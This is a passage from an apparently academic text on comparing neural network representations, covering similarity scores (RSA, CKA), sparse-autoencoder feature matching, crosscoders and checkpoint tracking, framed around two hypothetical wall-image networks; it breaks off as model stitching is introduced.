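|---|---|---|
| Bare wall | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Thin dark line | (3, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Stain | (0, 6) | (4, 2, −4) |
| Line and stain | (3, 6) | (5, 4, −2) |

The distances between activations are the same in both networks, although the activations themselves look unrelated. The bare wall is 3 from the line, 6 from the stain and about 6.7 from the photograph with both. The line is about 6.7 from the stain and 6 from the photograph with both. The stain is 3 from the photograph with both. Because all these distances match, the RSA score is 1. The similarities match too, so the CKA score is also 1. For example, K for the bare wall and the line is 6.75 in each network.

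Yet shadows usually caused the thin dark lines in A's training environment, and cracks usually caused them in B's. Even if we showed A a photograph of a shadow on one of its own walls and B a photograph of a crack on one of its own, the score would still be 1 as long as the photographs matched pixel for pixel. The score depends only on the activations, which depend only on the weights and the pixels.

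*Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that a linear probe reads a single projection of the geometry, while the full table of distances captures what any linear probe could read, once the researcher has made the noise equal in all directions. So if A and B score perfectly, and a probe can separate lines from stains in A, some probe can separate them equally well in B. But as with probes, we can't infer that either network uses the information, or that it represents shadows instead of dark lines.

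### Do capable networks converge?

Much of the recent interest in these scores comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Landau and Keren (2026) recount in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Huh and colleagues measured how closely the similarities in one model matched those in another. The match improved as models grew larger and did better on standard benchmarks, even when the two had different architectures or one processed language and the other images. Huh and colleagues proposed that the models were converging because all were learning to approximate the same underlying reality.

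However, layer size alone can raise a similarity score. Suppose two unrelated layers, each with p units, respond to n inputs with independent random numbers. Their expected CKA score is roughly p / (n + p). For 1,000 inputs, this gives 0.09 if the layers have 100 units each, but 0.8 if they have 4,000. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret until we know what unrelated networks of the same size would get. We can find this out by shuffling the inputs for one network, so that its response to each photograph is compared with the other network's response to a different one.

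Fabian Gröger and colleagues raised a problem of this kind in 2026. According to Landau and Keren, they proved that larger models have more opportunities for accidental correlations, and many of the reported effects disappeared when they corrected for this. Some more modest agreement remained, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) describes as a matter of local neighbourhoods. Two networks may agree on which few pictures are most like a given picture of a dog, for instance, without agreeing on how dogs, ships and faces are arranged overall. Gröger and colleagues called this view "Aristotelian". It is a weaker claim than Huh and colleagues made, but the remaining agreement still needs explaining.

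*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes that systems develop similar representations where they face similar constraints, including their surroundings, senses, goals and resources. For an artificial network, the constraints include its architecture, training data and objective. This explanation doesn't require a single best representation of reality. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet markings on flowers but not red.

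On this view, the networks researchers have compared may agree because people made them for human purposes. Image networks learn from photographs people took of places where people live, and often learn categories people named. Many also have architectures inspired by human vision. A and B have much of this in common, even though their lines have different causes. If their geometries matched, we couldn't tell whether this was because any capable network would develop that geometry or because both learned from photographs of walls.

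If all capable systems approach one best representation, differences between them should mostly be errors or noise. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful, such as the bee's ultraviolet vision. They also point out that most image networks rely more on texture than people do, and less on overall shape. A defender of convergence could answer that these systems aren't yet capable enough or haven't seen enough data. Bosch and colleagues doubt that more data and a larger brain would give a bee human representations, but they accept that nobody has settled what would happen in the limit.

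They allow that some representations could be universal. Echolocation, vision and whiskers provide very different information, but all can indicate a solid object in the way. They propose comparing networks whose data, architectures and objectives differ much more than those compared so far, to see which still agree. This would be more informative about the content of the representations than adding another large model trained on photographs and text from the web.

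Landau and Keren argue that even if networks from very different environments did converge, this wouldn't settle what they represent. A similarity score shows which responses resemble each other, but that doesn't solve the disjunction problem. To decide between candidate contents, a researcher would have to identify the vehicles, find out which later parts of the network use them, and explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task.

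Landau and Keren allow for a modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. That version doesn't need a theory of content. Their objection applies to the stronger claim that the models increasingly represent the structure of reality, which they think Huh and colleagues invited by comparing convergence in AI to the progress of science towards truth. In the four-photograph example, A and B have converged perfectly, but we still can't say whether either represents shadows.

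### High scores for different features

In that example, A and B at least responded to the same property of the photographs. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) showed that two systems can get a high score even when they respond to different properties. Suppose one system responds only to how shiny objects are and another only to their shape. A balloon and a light bulb are similar in both respects, and a dog differs from them in both. Both systems would therefore represent the same pairs as similar and the same pairs as different.

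The first study by Dujmović and colleagues used two simple mathematical systems. One compared inputs by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. For one set of made-up points, standing in for birds and bicycles, the distances and angles increased together, so the two systems' geometries correlated strongly. For another set, standing in for dogs and aeroplanes, they didn't, and the correlation was low. The researchers call the misleading agreement a mimic effect, and the dependence of the score on the choice of inputs a modulation effect.

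In the second study, they trained versions of VGG-16, an image network, on small pictures from ten categories. One version learned from ordinary pictures. Three others learned from pictures with a single added pixel whose location indicated the category. These three classified pictures with the pixel perfectly but performed near chance without it, so they had learned to rely only on the pixel. The version trained on ordinary pictures did equally well with and without the pixel.

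The three pixel networks differed only in where the pixels were placed. For the first, Dujmović and colleagues chose ten locations so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the ordinary network. If that network represented cats and dogs similarly, the pixel for cats would be close to the pixel for dogs. For the second network, the two sets of distances were unrelated, and for the third, they were negatively correlated.

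When the test pictures included the pixels, the first pixel network's RSA score with the ordinary network was almost as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The other two pixel networks scored much lower. When the test pictures had no pixels, all three scores were low. Moving the pixels also lowered the first network's score considerably, which suggests that the pixel affected more than its final classification step. If the network had otherwise learned much the same representation as the ordinary one, moving the pixels should have made little difference.

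The third study replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. A network that relied entirely on a small added patch matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a network trained on natural images did, as long as the distances between the patches followed those in the recordings. The monkeys had seen the pictures without the patches, so the two systems were responding to different images.

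These experiments show that misleading scores are possible, but the researchers had to arrange the pixels to produce them. To address this, Dujmović and colleagues based the pixel placement in the fourth study only on how categories are organised, without consulting any brain data. The pictures came from six categories, divided into animate (human and animal faces and bodies) and inanimate. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other, and those for faces closer still. A network trained on these pictures matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as one trained on natural images. The match was significantly worse when the pixels were placed randomly.

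Many properties of real pictures probably follow the same hierarchy. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that used only texture could have much the same geometry as one that used only shape. Dujmović and colleagues didn't show that this explains any particular published result. They think RSA works well when a researcher compares a system with an explicit hypothesis, such as a table of distances calculated from the brightness of each image. They criticise its use for comparing two complex systems when nobody knows which properties determine the geometry of either.

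Someone who agrees with Churchland could reply that the pixel network and the ordinary network represent the same things, because a representation is just its position among other representations. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the two networks have the same representations when tested on pictures with the pixel and different ones when tested without it, even though neither network has changed. It also hides a difference that matters to anyone who wants to know how the networks classify pictures.

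For A and B, the obvious precaution is to calculate the score on photographs from a cue-conflict test, in which shadows, soft edges and cables vary independently. If A had learned to use soft edges and B to use flaking plaster, their geometries could match on ordinary walls but should differ on these photographs. If both responded only to thin dark lines, the score would stay high but would not settle the question of distal content.

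### Low scores for the same features

A low score can also mislead. Many researchers think networks encode more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Two networks could have the same features but overlap them differently. Suppose two networks each have two units and three features, for lines, stains and bricks. In the first, the directions for lines and stains are at right angles, and the direction for bricks is halfway between them. In the second, the directions for lines and bricks are at right angles, and the direction for stains is halfway between them. If the features are uncorrelated and all the directions have length 1, the expected similarity score is 0.8, not 1.

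This figure follows from a result in Liu and colleagues. Let G be the table of dot products between a network's feature directions, with 1s on the diagonal in this example. With many inputs and uncorrelated features, both RSA (calculated with dot products) and the simple version of CKA approach

Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) × Tr(G₂²)),

where Tr(G₁G₂) means multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the results. In the example, this is 4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8. The features themselves don't appear in the formula. Only the overlaps between their directions do.

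The effect can be much larger. If two networks each pack the same n features into m units along independent random directions, and m is much smaller than n, the expected score is roughly m/n. With 1,000 shared features and 100 units, it is about 0.1. The networks may still retain the information, because when only a few features are active at once, their combined activity is often enough to identify them. Liu and colleagues also found cases where two networks with only some features in common scored higher than two with identical features, because the second pair packed its features more tightly.

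Superposition could help explain why larger models look more alike. It makes related networks look less alike when they are small, and larger models may have less need to pack features together. Accidental correlation is a competing explanation, because it makes unrelated networks look more alike as they grow. A similarity score that rises with model size could reflect either effect, or a real increase in shared features.

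If superposition hides similarity, separating the features should reveal it. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested this first on small networks that learned to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting values and confirmed that the two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and measured how well one network's units could be matched with the other's, before and after replacing the units with autoencoder features.

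The match improved considerably with 16 and 32 units but got worse with 8, possibly because the two 8-unit networks had few features in common. The results for full-sized image networks were also mixed. In a deep layer of ResNet50, autoencoder features matched better than units did, but in a middle layer they matched worse. In a vision transformer, they matched better in both. When Longon and colleagues used a linear map to predict one network's activity from another's, replacing the units of the first network with features generally helped, but replacing both networks' units usually made the predictions worse. They suspect that the two autoencoders' errors add up.

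Liu and colleagues found a similar improvement when they compared DINO and CLIP, two kinds of image model. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's sparse features predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained the autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activity from the other's features, which may account for some of the improvement. Separately trained autoencoders avoid that problem, but as Paulo and Belrose found, they can learn different dictionaries from the same activations, which would make two networks look less alike than they are.

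A low score is therefore weak evidence that A and B have different features. If separating the features raises the score, the networks respond to more of the same properties than we thought. The calculation still doesn't include what causes those properties on A's and B's walls.

### Recovering labels from relations alone

The best evidence for the other side comes from cases where relations are distinctive enough to reveal what each part of a network stands for. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output units, and tried to identify the digit each unit stood for without feeding the networks any images.

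Lässig used the weights leading into the output units. Two units are similar if they give similar weights to the same hidden units, as the units for two digits of similar shape might. The similarities between the ten units form a table, and if the relations between digits are distinctive, only one labelling of the units will fit it. Lässig averaged the tables from five networks with known labels to make a reference, then tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the units in each of ten new networks and chose the one whose table came closest to the reference.

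The method labelled every unit correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden units. In networks trained without dropout, it labelled 38% correctly, compared with 10% expected by chance. The two kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so good performance doesn't guarantee distinctive relations. The method also worked well when the reference and test networks had different numbers and sizes of hidden layers.

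The labels were easier to recover when there were more relations. With only two output units, accuracy was exactly at chance, because the first is as similar to the second as the second is to the first. The four photographs have a similar problem because their activations form a rectangle. Rotating it by 180 degrees swaps the bare wall with the photograph that has both a line and a stain, and swaps the line with the stain, but leaves the distances unchanged. Without labels, we therefore can't use the distances to identify the photographs. Adding a photograph whose activations break the symmetry would help.

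Lässig takes the results to show that relations inside a network can determine its content, and anticipates the objection that the reference acts as an outside interpreter. Lässig replies that someone can choose to read a string of bits as a picture or as music, whereas this method finds structure that is already in the network. That is a good reason to think the labels aren't arbitrary. But the labels in the reference came from people who knew what each output unit was for, and the reference networks were trained on the same collection of digits as the test networks. The relations can therefore identify which unit corresponds to the reference unit for 7, but they don't explain why either unit represents sevens.

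Lässig acknowledges that the measurements assume a context, including the dataset, but argues that this may be only a practical limitation. Another decoder distinguished networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for the others. Perhaps a decoder trained on enough kinds of network could identify the context too.

For many pairs of environments, this may be right. Shadows on A's walls move with the sun and fall beside cables, while cracks on B's walls may branch or appear beside flaking plaster. If the networks learned these relations, a decoder with suitable references might identify which network was trained on which walls. But the twin networks have identical weights, so any decoder that uses only weights or activations must give them the same labels. If Burge's view extends to networks, one set of labels would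 be wrong. On an internalist view, both sets would be correct, and Lässig's results would show that a network's internal content can be quite specific.

### Translating without paired examples

RSA and CKA need paired inputs, because the researcher has to know which response in B goes with which in A. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues reported that they could translate between the embedding spaces of different text models without knowing which embeddings came from the same text. Each embedding represented a whole piece of text, not a single word.

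The embeddings from each model can be plotted as a cloud of points. If texts about law form a large cluster in both clouds, texts about cooking form a smaller one, and the clusters are arranged similarly, there may be only one good way to lay the first cloud over the second. A method that finds this alignment can translate an embedding from the first model into the second model's space. This is like Lässig's search over possible orders, except that the method has to find a map between whole spaces and needs no labelled reference.

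A successful translation is stronger evidence of shared structure than a high score on paired inputs, because the method finds it without information about which points should correspond. Fodor and Lepore's first objection has little force against this method, since it constructs a common space from relations within each model. Accidental agreement is also a less likely explanation for a successful translation, at least if researchers check the translations on held-out texts.

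But the models' environments overlap a great deal, because the models learn from text people wrote about the same world, often from some of the same websites. The method also requires the two collections of text being embedded to have roughly the same mix of subjects. If one consisted mostly of legal documents and the other mostly of recipes, aligning their embeddings could match law with cooking. The method's success therefore supports Bosch and colleagues' explanation as much as Huh and colleagues', because both predict that models trained on human text will develop similar structures.

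Suppose we apply the same method to A and B, using photographs of each network's own walls. Half of each collection shows a bare wall and half shows a thin dark line, and the two networks respond to lines and bare walls in proportionate ways. The clouds match, and the method translates A's response to a line into B's response to a line. It could pass every check on new photographs from the two collections. Yet shadows caused 98% of A's responses to lines, and cracks caused 98% of the responses in B that the method matched with them.

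On Segal's view, the translation has preserved the content, which covers both shadows and cracks. On Shea's view, it has changed "shadow" to "crack" if A learned to estimate the direction of the light and B learned to estimate damage. More photographs of the same walls wouldn't help us decide between these views, because they would only add points to clouds that already match. A better test is to put a translated response into B and see what B does with it. If A's response to a shadow raises B's estimate of structural damage, the two networks use matching responses for different purposes.

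## Matching individual features across networks and training checkpoints

A high similarity score between A and B does not show which of B's features corresponds to A's line feature, or whether any single one does. To find out, a researcher has to match the features one by one.

### Finding the best assignment

She starts by showing both networks the same photographs and recording how active each feature is on each photograph. Then she correlates every feature in A with every feature in B. Suppose each network has three features and she gets these hypothetical correlations:

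| | B's feature 1 | B's feature 2 | B's feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's line feature | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A's stain feature | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A's brick feature | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If she takes the highest correlation first, she pairs the line feature with feature 1. The stain feature then has to go with feature 2 and the brick feature with feature 3, for a total of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.9. Swapping the partners of the line and stain features gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3, the highest total of the six possible assignments. Nobody could try every assignment for a dictionary of 16,384 features, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one efficiently.

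The best overall assignment can still mismatch individual features. In this example, it separates the line feature from its closest counterpart. It would also give every feature a partner even if all the correlations were poor, so researchers usually count only pairs with correlations above a threshold, often 0.7. Some let several features share a nearest counterpart instead of requiring one-to-one pairs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found nearly identical sets of matched features with both methods.

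A sparse autoencoder has two directions for each feature. The encoder direction is used to compute how active the feature is from the network's activations, and the decoder direction is what the autoencoder adds to rebuild those activations. If two dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network, the researcher can compare their directions by cosine similarity, without using any photographs. The axes of A and B don't correspond, so to compare their features she needs correlations or a fitted map between the two spaces.

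The correlation between two features depends on the photographs used to measure it. Suppose one feature is 1 for any thin dark line and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 only for shadows. Across 500 photographs of bare walls, 490 of shadows and 10 of cracks, with shadows and cracks in the same proportions as on A's walls, their correlation is 0.98. With 10 photographs of shadows and 490 of cracks instead, as on B's walls, it is 0.10. A researcher who used only A's photographs would match two features that disagree about almost every line on B's walls.

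### The random-seed baseline

Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoder dictionaries that differed only in the random seed used to set the autoencoder's starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, compared with the 30% already reported for Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

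Many of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The algorithm paired it with a feature that responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Both dictionaries were for the same model, so finding the citation feature in one model's dictionary and not in another's would not by itself show that the first model was trained on more legal text.

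These percentages can't serve as a baseline for other studies, because Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, that longer training increased the overlap, and that some kinds of autoencoder were much more stable than others. A baseline has to use the same kind and size of dictionary as the comparison, with different random seeds. They learned that every autoencoder in one public collection had started from the same seed, and suspected that other researchers' success in matching features across its layers depended on this.

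Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder's dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar direction. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

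An unstable feature may still reflect something real in the network. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves for a simple linear autoencoder that different sets of directions can give exactly the same reconstructions, as in the earlier example of shadows and cracks. Training an autoencoder to keep few features active usually determines which set it learns. But when a network represents many features in a few dimensions, several sets may do almost equally well, and the random seed can determine which one the autoencoder learns.

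Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 80 features freely and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace spanned by one dictionary's unstable features closely fitted the unstable features in other dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way. But if A's feature has no match in B's dictionary, a researcher should check whether several of B's features reproduce it together before concluding that B lacks it.

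### More data and atomic features

More training data makes dictionaries more reproducible, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one kind of autoencoder, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with the reference by Paulo and Belrose's rule, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. Both preserved the model's next-word predictions nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that a dictionary's individual features are reproducible.

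A looser rule, requiring only that the encoder and decoder directions lead to the same counterpart, would already have matched 67% of features at 5 million tokens, although few of those pairs were close. In another kind of autoencoder, one moderately aligned pair consisted of a feature for medical topics and one for mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared their starting values. If so, runs with independent seeds might match even fewer features.

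Even with more data, about 8% of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries were unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data leads to the same features if, among other conditions, there is only one best dictionary and training finds it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which a network's activations would have a unique best dictionary of features. The activations must be exact sums of directions from a dictionary of M, with at most K active for any input, and the inputs must be varied enough to include every combination. Under these conditions, no other exact dictionary can use fewer active features per input, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K at once. Peng and colleagues call the features in this unique dictionary atomic.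 They compare it to a vocabulary for someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. The word "sidewalktree" would be useful, but describing a tree alone would then take a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so it is more efficient to have a separate word for each.

The theory predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atomic features common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, using five overlapping or separate collections of text. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

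This is good evidence that the shared directions don't come merely from similar statistics in the texts. It is harder to say how much of the mismatch the texts caused, because the range of 26% to 59% includes the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found when the text hadn't changed. The models and matching rules differed, so we can't subtract one figure from another. Each comparison also used a single embedding model and varied only the text for the autoencoder, so the result is evidence about how reliably dictionaries describe one network, not about whether networks trained in different environments develop the same features. Finding atomic features also wouldn't tell us what they represent, since A's line feature could be atomic whether it represents shadows or lines.

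### How large a mismatch has to be

To compare A and B, the researcher needs one baseline for the autoencoders and another for the networks. She can get the first by training several autoencoders on A, and the second by retraining A on the same walls from different starting weights. Suppose two dictionaries for A share 60% of their features, dictionaries for A and its retrained versions share 40% to 46%, and dictionaries for A and B share 42%. More than half of A's features then have no match in B, but this is no evidence that the walls made a difference, because retraining A on the same walls produces about as much mismatch. If A and B shared only 20%, and retrained versions of B gave similar figures, the difference in environment would be a much better explanation.

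The mismatch between networks from different environments has to be clearly larger than the mismatches among networks from the same environment, measured with the same photographs and the same kind of dictionary, so no fixed percentage can serve as the threshold.

To interpret a feature's absence from networks trained in another environment, we need to know how often it reappears when networks are retrained in the same one. Suppose a feature reappears in 30% of the dictionaries for retrained versions of A. Even if the environment made no difference, the dictionaries for five networks trained on B's walls would all lack it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For a feature that reappears 95% of the time, the probability is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Only the second feature's absence would be strong evidence that the environment matters, particularly when a dictionary contains thousands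 of features that could be missing by chance.

### Training one dictionary for both networks

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one for both networks. In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which does this by giving each feature one activation and two decoder directions. For an input x, let fⱼ(x) be the activation of feature j, and let dⱼᴬ and dⱼᴮ be its directions in A and B. The crosscoder reconstructs the two networks' activations as

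ĥᴬ = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼᴬ and ĥᴮ = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼᴮ,

leaving out constant terms, and its training minimises

‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λΣⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty, which discourages using more or larger features than necessary. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly reconstructs the activations of several models from one shared set of concepts.

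Researchers distinguish shared features from those specific to one network by comparing the lengths of a feature's directions in networks A and B, using the ratio ‖dⱼᴬ‖ / (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖). If both lengths are 3, the ratio is 0.5 and the feature appears to be shared. If the length is 3 in A and 0 in B, the ratio is 1 and the feature appears to belong to A alone.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its official chat-tuned version and found two ways that the L1 penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

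They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that λ is 0.4 and that, on some input, a feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs a true contribution s as c, the loss is (s − c)² + 0.4c, which is lowest when c = s − 0.2. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 0.8 units in the chat model and none in the base model. Fine-tuning then appears to have created the feature, although the base model already had it in a weaker form.

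In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature as two specific ones, one with a direction only in A and the other with a direction only in B. A shared feature adds fⱼ(‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖) to the penalty. Two specific features that are active on the same inputs add fⱼ‖dⱼᴬ‖ + fⱼ‖dⱼᴮ‖, which is the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favor combining them. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

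To check whether a feature was specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues found the scale at which its contribution best fit each model's activations. If the base model's scale is close to zero relative to the chat model's, the feature is probably specific to the chat model. If the two scales are similar, both models have it. Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features failed the check. Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. This rule doesn't push small contributions to zero, and representing one feature twice uses up two of the limited places. Most of the remaining chat-only features passed the check.

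Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake of missing features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, attribute this risk to training, which favours features that help reconstruct both models. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model by fixing the other model's directions in that part at zero. On artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the truly model-specific features but generally produced more false ones too.

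They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. This pair is a closer parallel to A and B than a model and its fine-tuned version, because the two companies trained their models separately. But the comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from the original training text or from later tuning.

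In this design, a direction of length zero is not evidence that a feature is specific to one model, because the researchers set it to zero themselves. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore fitted a separate linear map between the two models and used it to translate each feature's direction from one model to the other. They added the original direction to one model's activations and the translated direction to the other's, then had a language model rate how similar the resulting texts were. The reserved features transferred less well than the most one-sided features from a standard crosscoder, which supports the claim that more of the reserved features were specific to one model.

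A crosscoder trained on the activations of A and B for the same photographs would probably find one shared line feature, because the two networks' features respond similarly regardless of what darkened the walls.

### Following features through training

Developers often save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Comparing checkpoints is easier than comparing A with B because each checkpoint develops from the one before.

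*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and matches features in consecutive dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, accepting a pair if the correlation between their activations is at least 0.5. A chain of accepted matches forms a lineage. The first and last features in a long lineage may not be similar, because changes can add up across matches. If two consecutive matches each have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the first and third features can be as low as −0.5. Random differences between dictionaries can also break a lineage even when the network has barely changed.

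A single crosscoder trained on several checkpoints can track the same feature from one to the next. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained one on checkpoints of Pythia 1B taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. They estimated how much each feature contributed at each checkpoint to choosing the right verb form for a subject. A feature for the word fragment "-ists" mattered mostly at the first two checkpoints. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had 68% of its total effect at the second checkpoint, and one for prepositions had 99% at the last. They conclude that the model gradually moved from representing particular tokens to representing more abstract categories.

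A feature can lose its effect on a task without disappearing. The feature for "man" had 52% of its total effect at the first checkpoint, 1% at the second and 46% at the last. These figures alone don't show whether the model lost the feature and learned it again, or kept it and temporarily relied on other features.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a single dictionary for 32 checkpoints but applied it to weights instead of activations. The weights came from the readout, the final part of a language model, which turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised most sharply between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. The paper also showed that changing only the readout can change a model's answer. After "The keys to the cabinet", the internal state of an early Pythia 1B checkpoint gave "is" a higher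 score than "are" with that checkpoint's own readout, but the correct "are" scored higher with the final readout.

Fine-tuning usually changes less. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly affected a small subset of its autoencoder features. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a crosscoder to sort the features that a base model shares with its fine-tuned version by whether fine-tuning preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected them. Each feature has one direction in each model, and the paper compares the lengths of the two directions and the angle between them. The angle is meaningful because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights, so the axes of the two spaces still roughly correspond.

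Some of what fine-tuning adds comes directly from the new training environment. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of their chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoder objectives aren't sensitive enough to find the small shifts that fine-tuning on a narrow task produces, so finding no change is weak evidence that a feature stayed the same.

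### A changed feature or a new one

Suppose engineers fine-tune A on B's walls and save many checkpoints. At the start A has a feature for all thin dark lines, and at the end it has one that responds only to cracks. Perhaps the line feature's direction moved slightly from each checkpoint to the next while its response to shadows gradually faded. Or perhaps the line feature disappeared while another feature grew along an unrelated direction, and both were active on cracks for a while. We would naturally say that one feature changed in the first case and that a new feature replaced it in the second. A researcher with only the first and last checkpoints might not be able to tell which had happened.

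Matching rules often decide by definition whether a feature has changed or been replaced. If a rule requires similar responses, a feature whose responses change enough counts as a new one. On equal numbers of bare walls, shadows and cracks, a feature for all lines and a feature for cracks alone have a correlation of exactly 0.5, just high enough to count as a match in *Features have life history*. On A's original walls the correlation would be 0.10, and the same rule would record the death of one feature and the birth of another.

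A standard crosscoder has a similar limitation, because each feature has a single activation shared by both models. If fine-tuning changes when a feature is active, the crosscoder needs additional features to describe the change. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish features created by chat-tuning from older ones whose activation patterns shifted. The dictionary used by He and colleagues is more flexible, since a feature can keep its index while its direction, its strength and the tokens it applies to all change. But because the method itself keeps the index fixed, a shared index doesn't prove that the feature stayed the same.

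The best evidence for a single changing feature would be that its direction and responses change little between closely spaced checkpoints, while the later layers that use it stay much the same or change just as gradually. There should also be no other feature that is equally continuous with the original. If the line feature split into one feature for soft-edged lines and another for hard-edged lines, both could be continuous with the original, and it might be arbitrary to call either one the original feature.

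Even good evidence that a feature at two checkpoints is the same one wouldn't show that its content had changed. A feature that stops responding to shadows may have come to represent cracks instead of lines. But on Buckner's theory, if the network was correcting its own errors, the feature may have represented cracks all along and become better at detecting them.

A feature's content could also change while the feature itself stays the same. Suppose the engineers freeze A's early layers and retrain only the later ones to estimate damage on B's walls. The line feature keeps its direction and its response to every photograph, so any method that compares directions or responses will find a perfect match. But on Shea's theory, the feature's content could change from "shadow" to "crack", because its correlation with cracks now explains the network's success. On Segal's view, the feature could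 keep its broad content, unless the retrained layers gave a reason to divide it.

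## Testing whether matched representations do the same work

The line features in A and B respond alike, but A uses its feature to estimate the light's direction and B uses its own to estimate damage. Similarity scores and feature matching can miss this difference.

### Joining two networks

In model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, a researcher joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. Between them she puts a small trainable map, called the stitch. If A≤ₗ is network A up to layer l, and B>ₗ is the rest of B after that layer, the joined network is

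B>ₗ ∘ s ∘ A≤ₗ,

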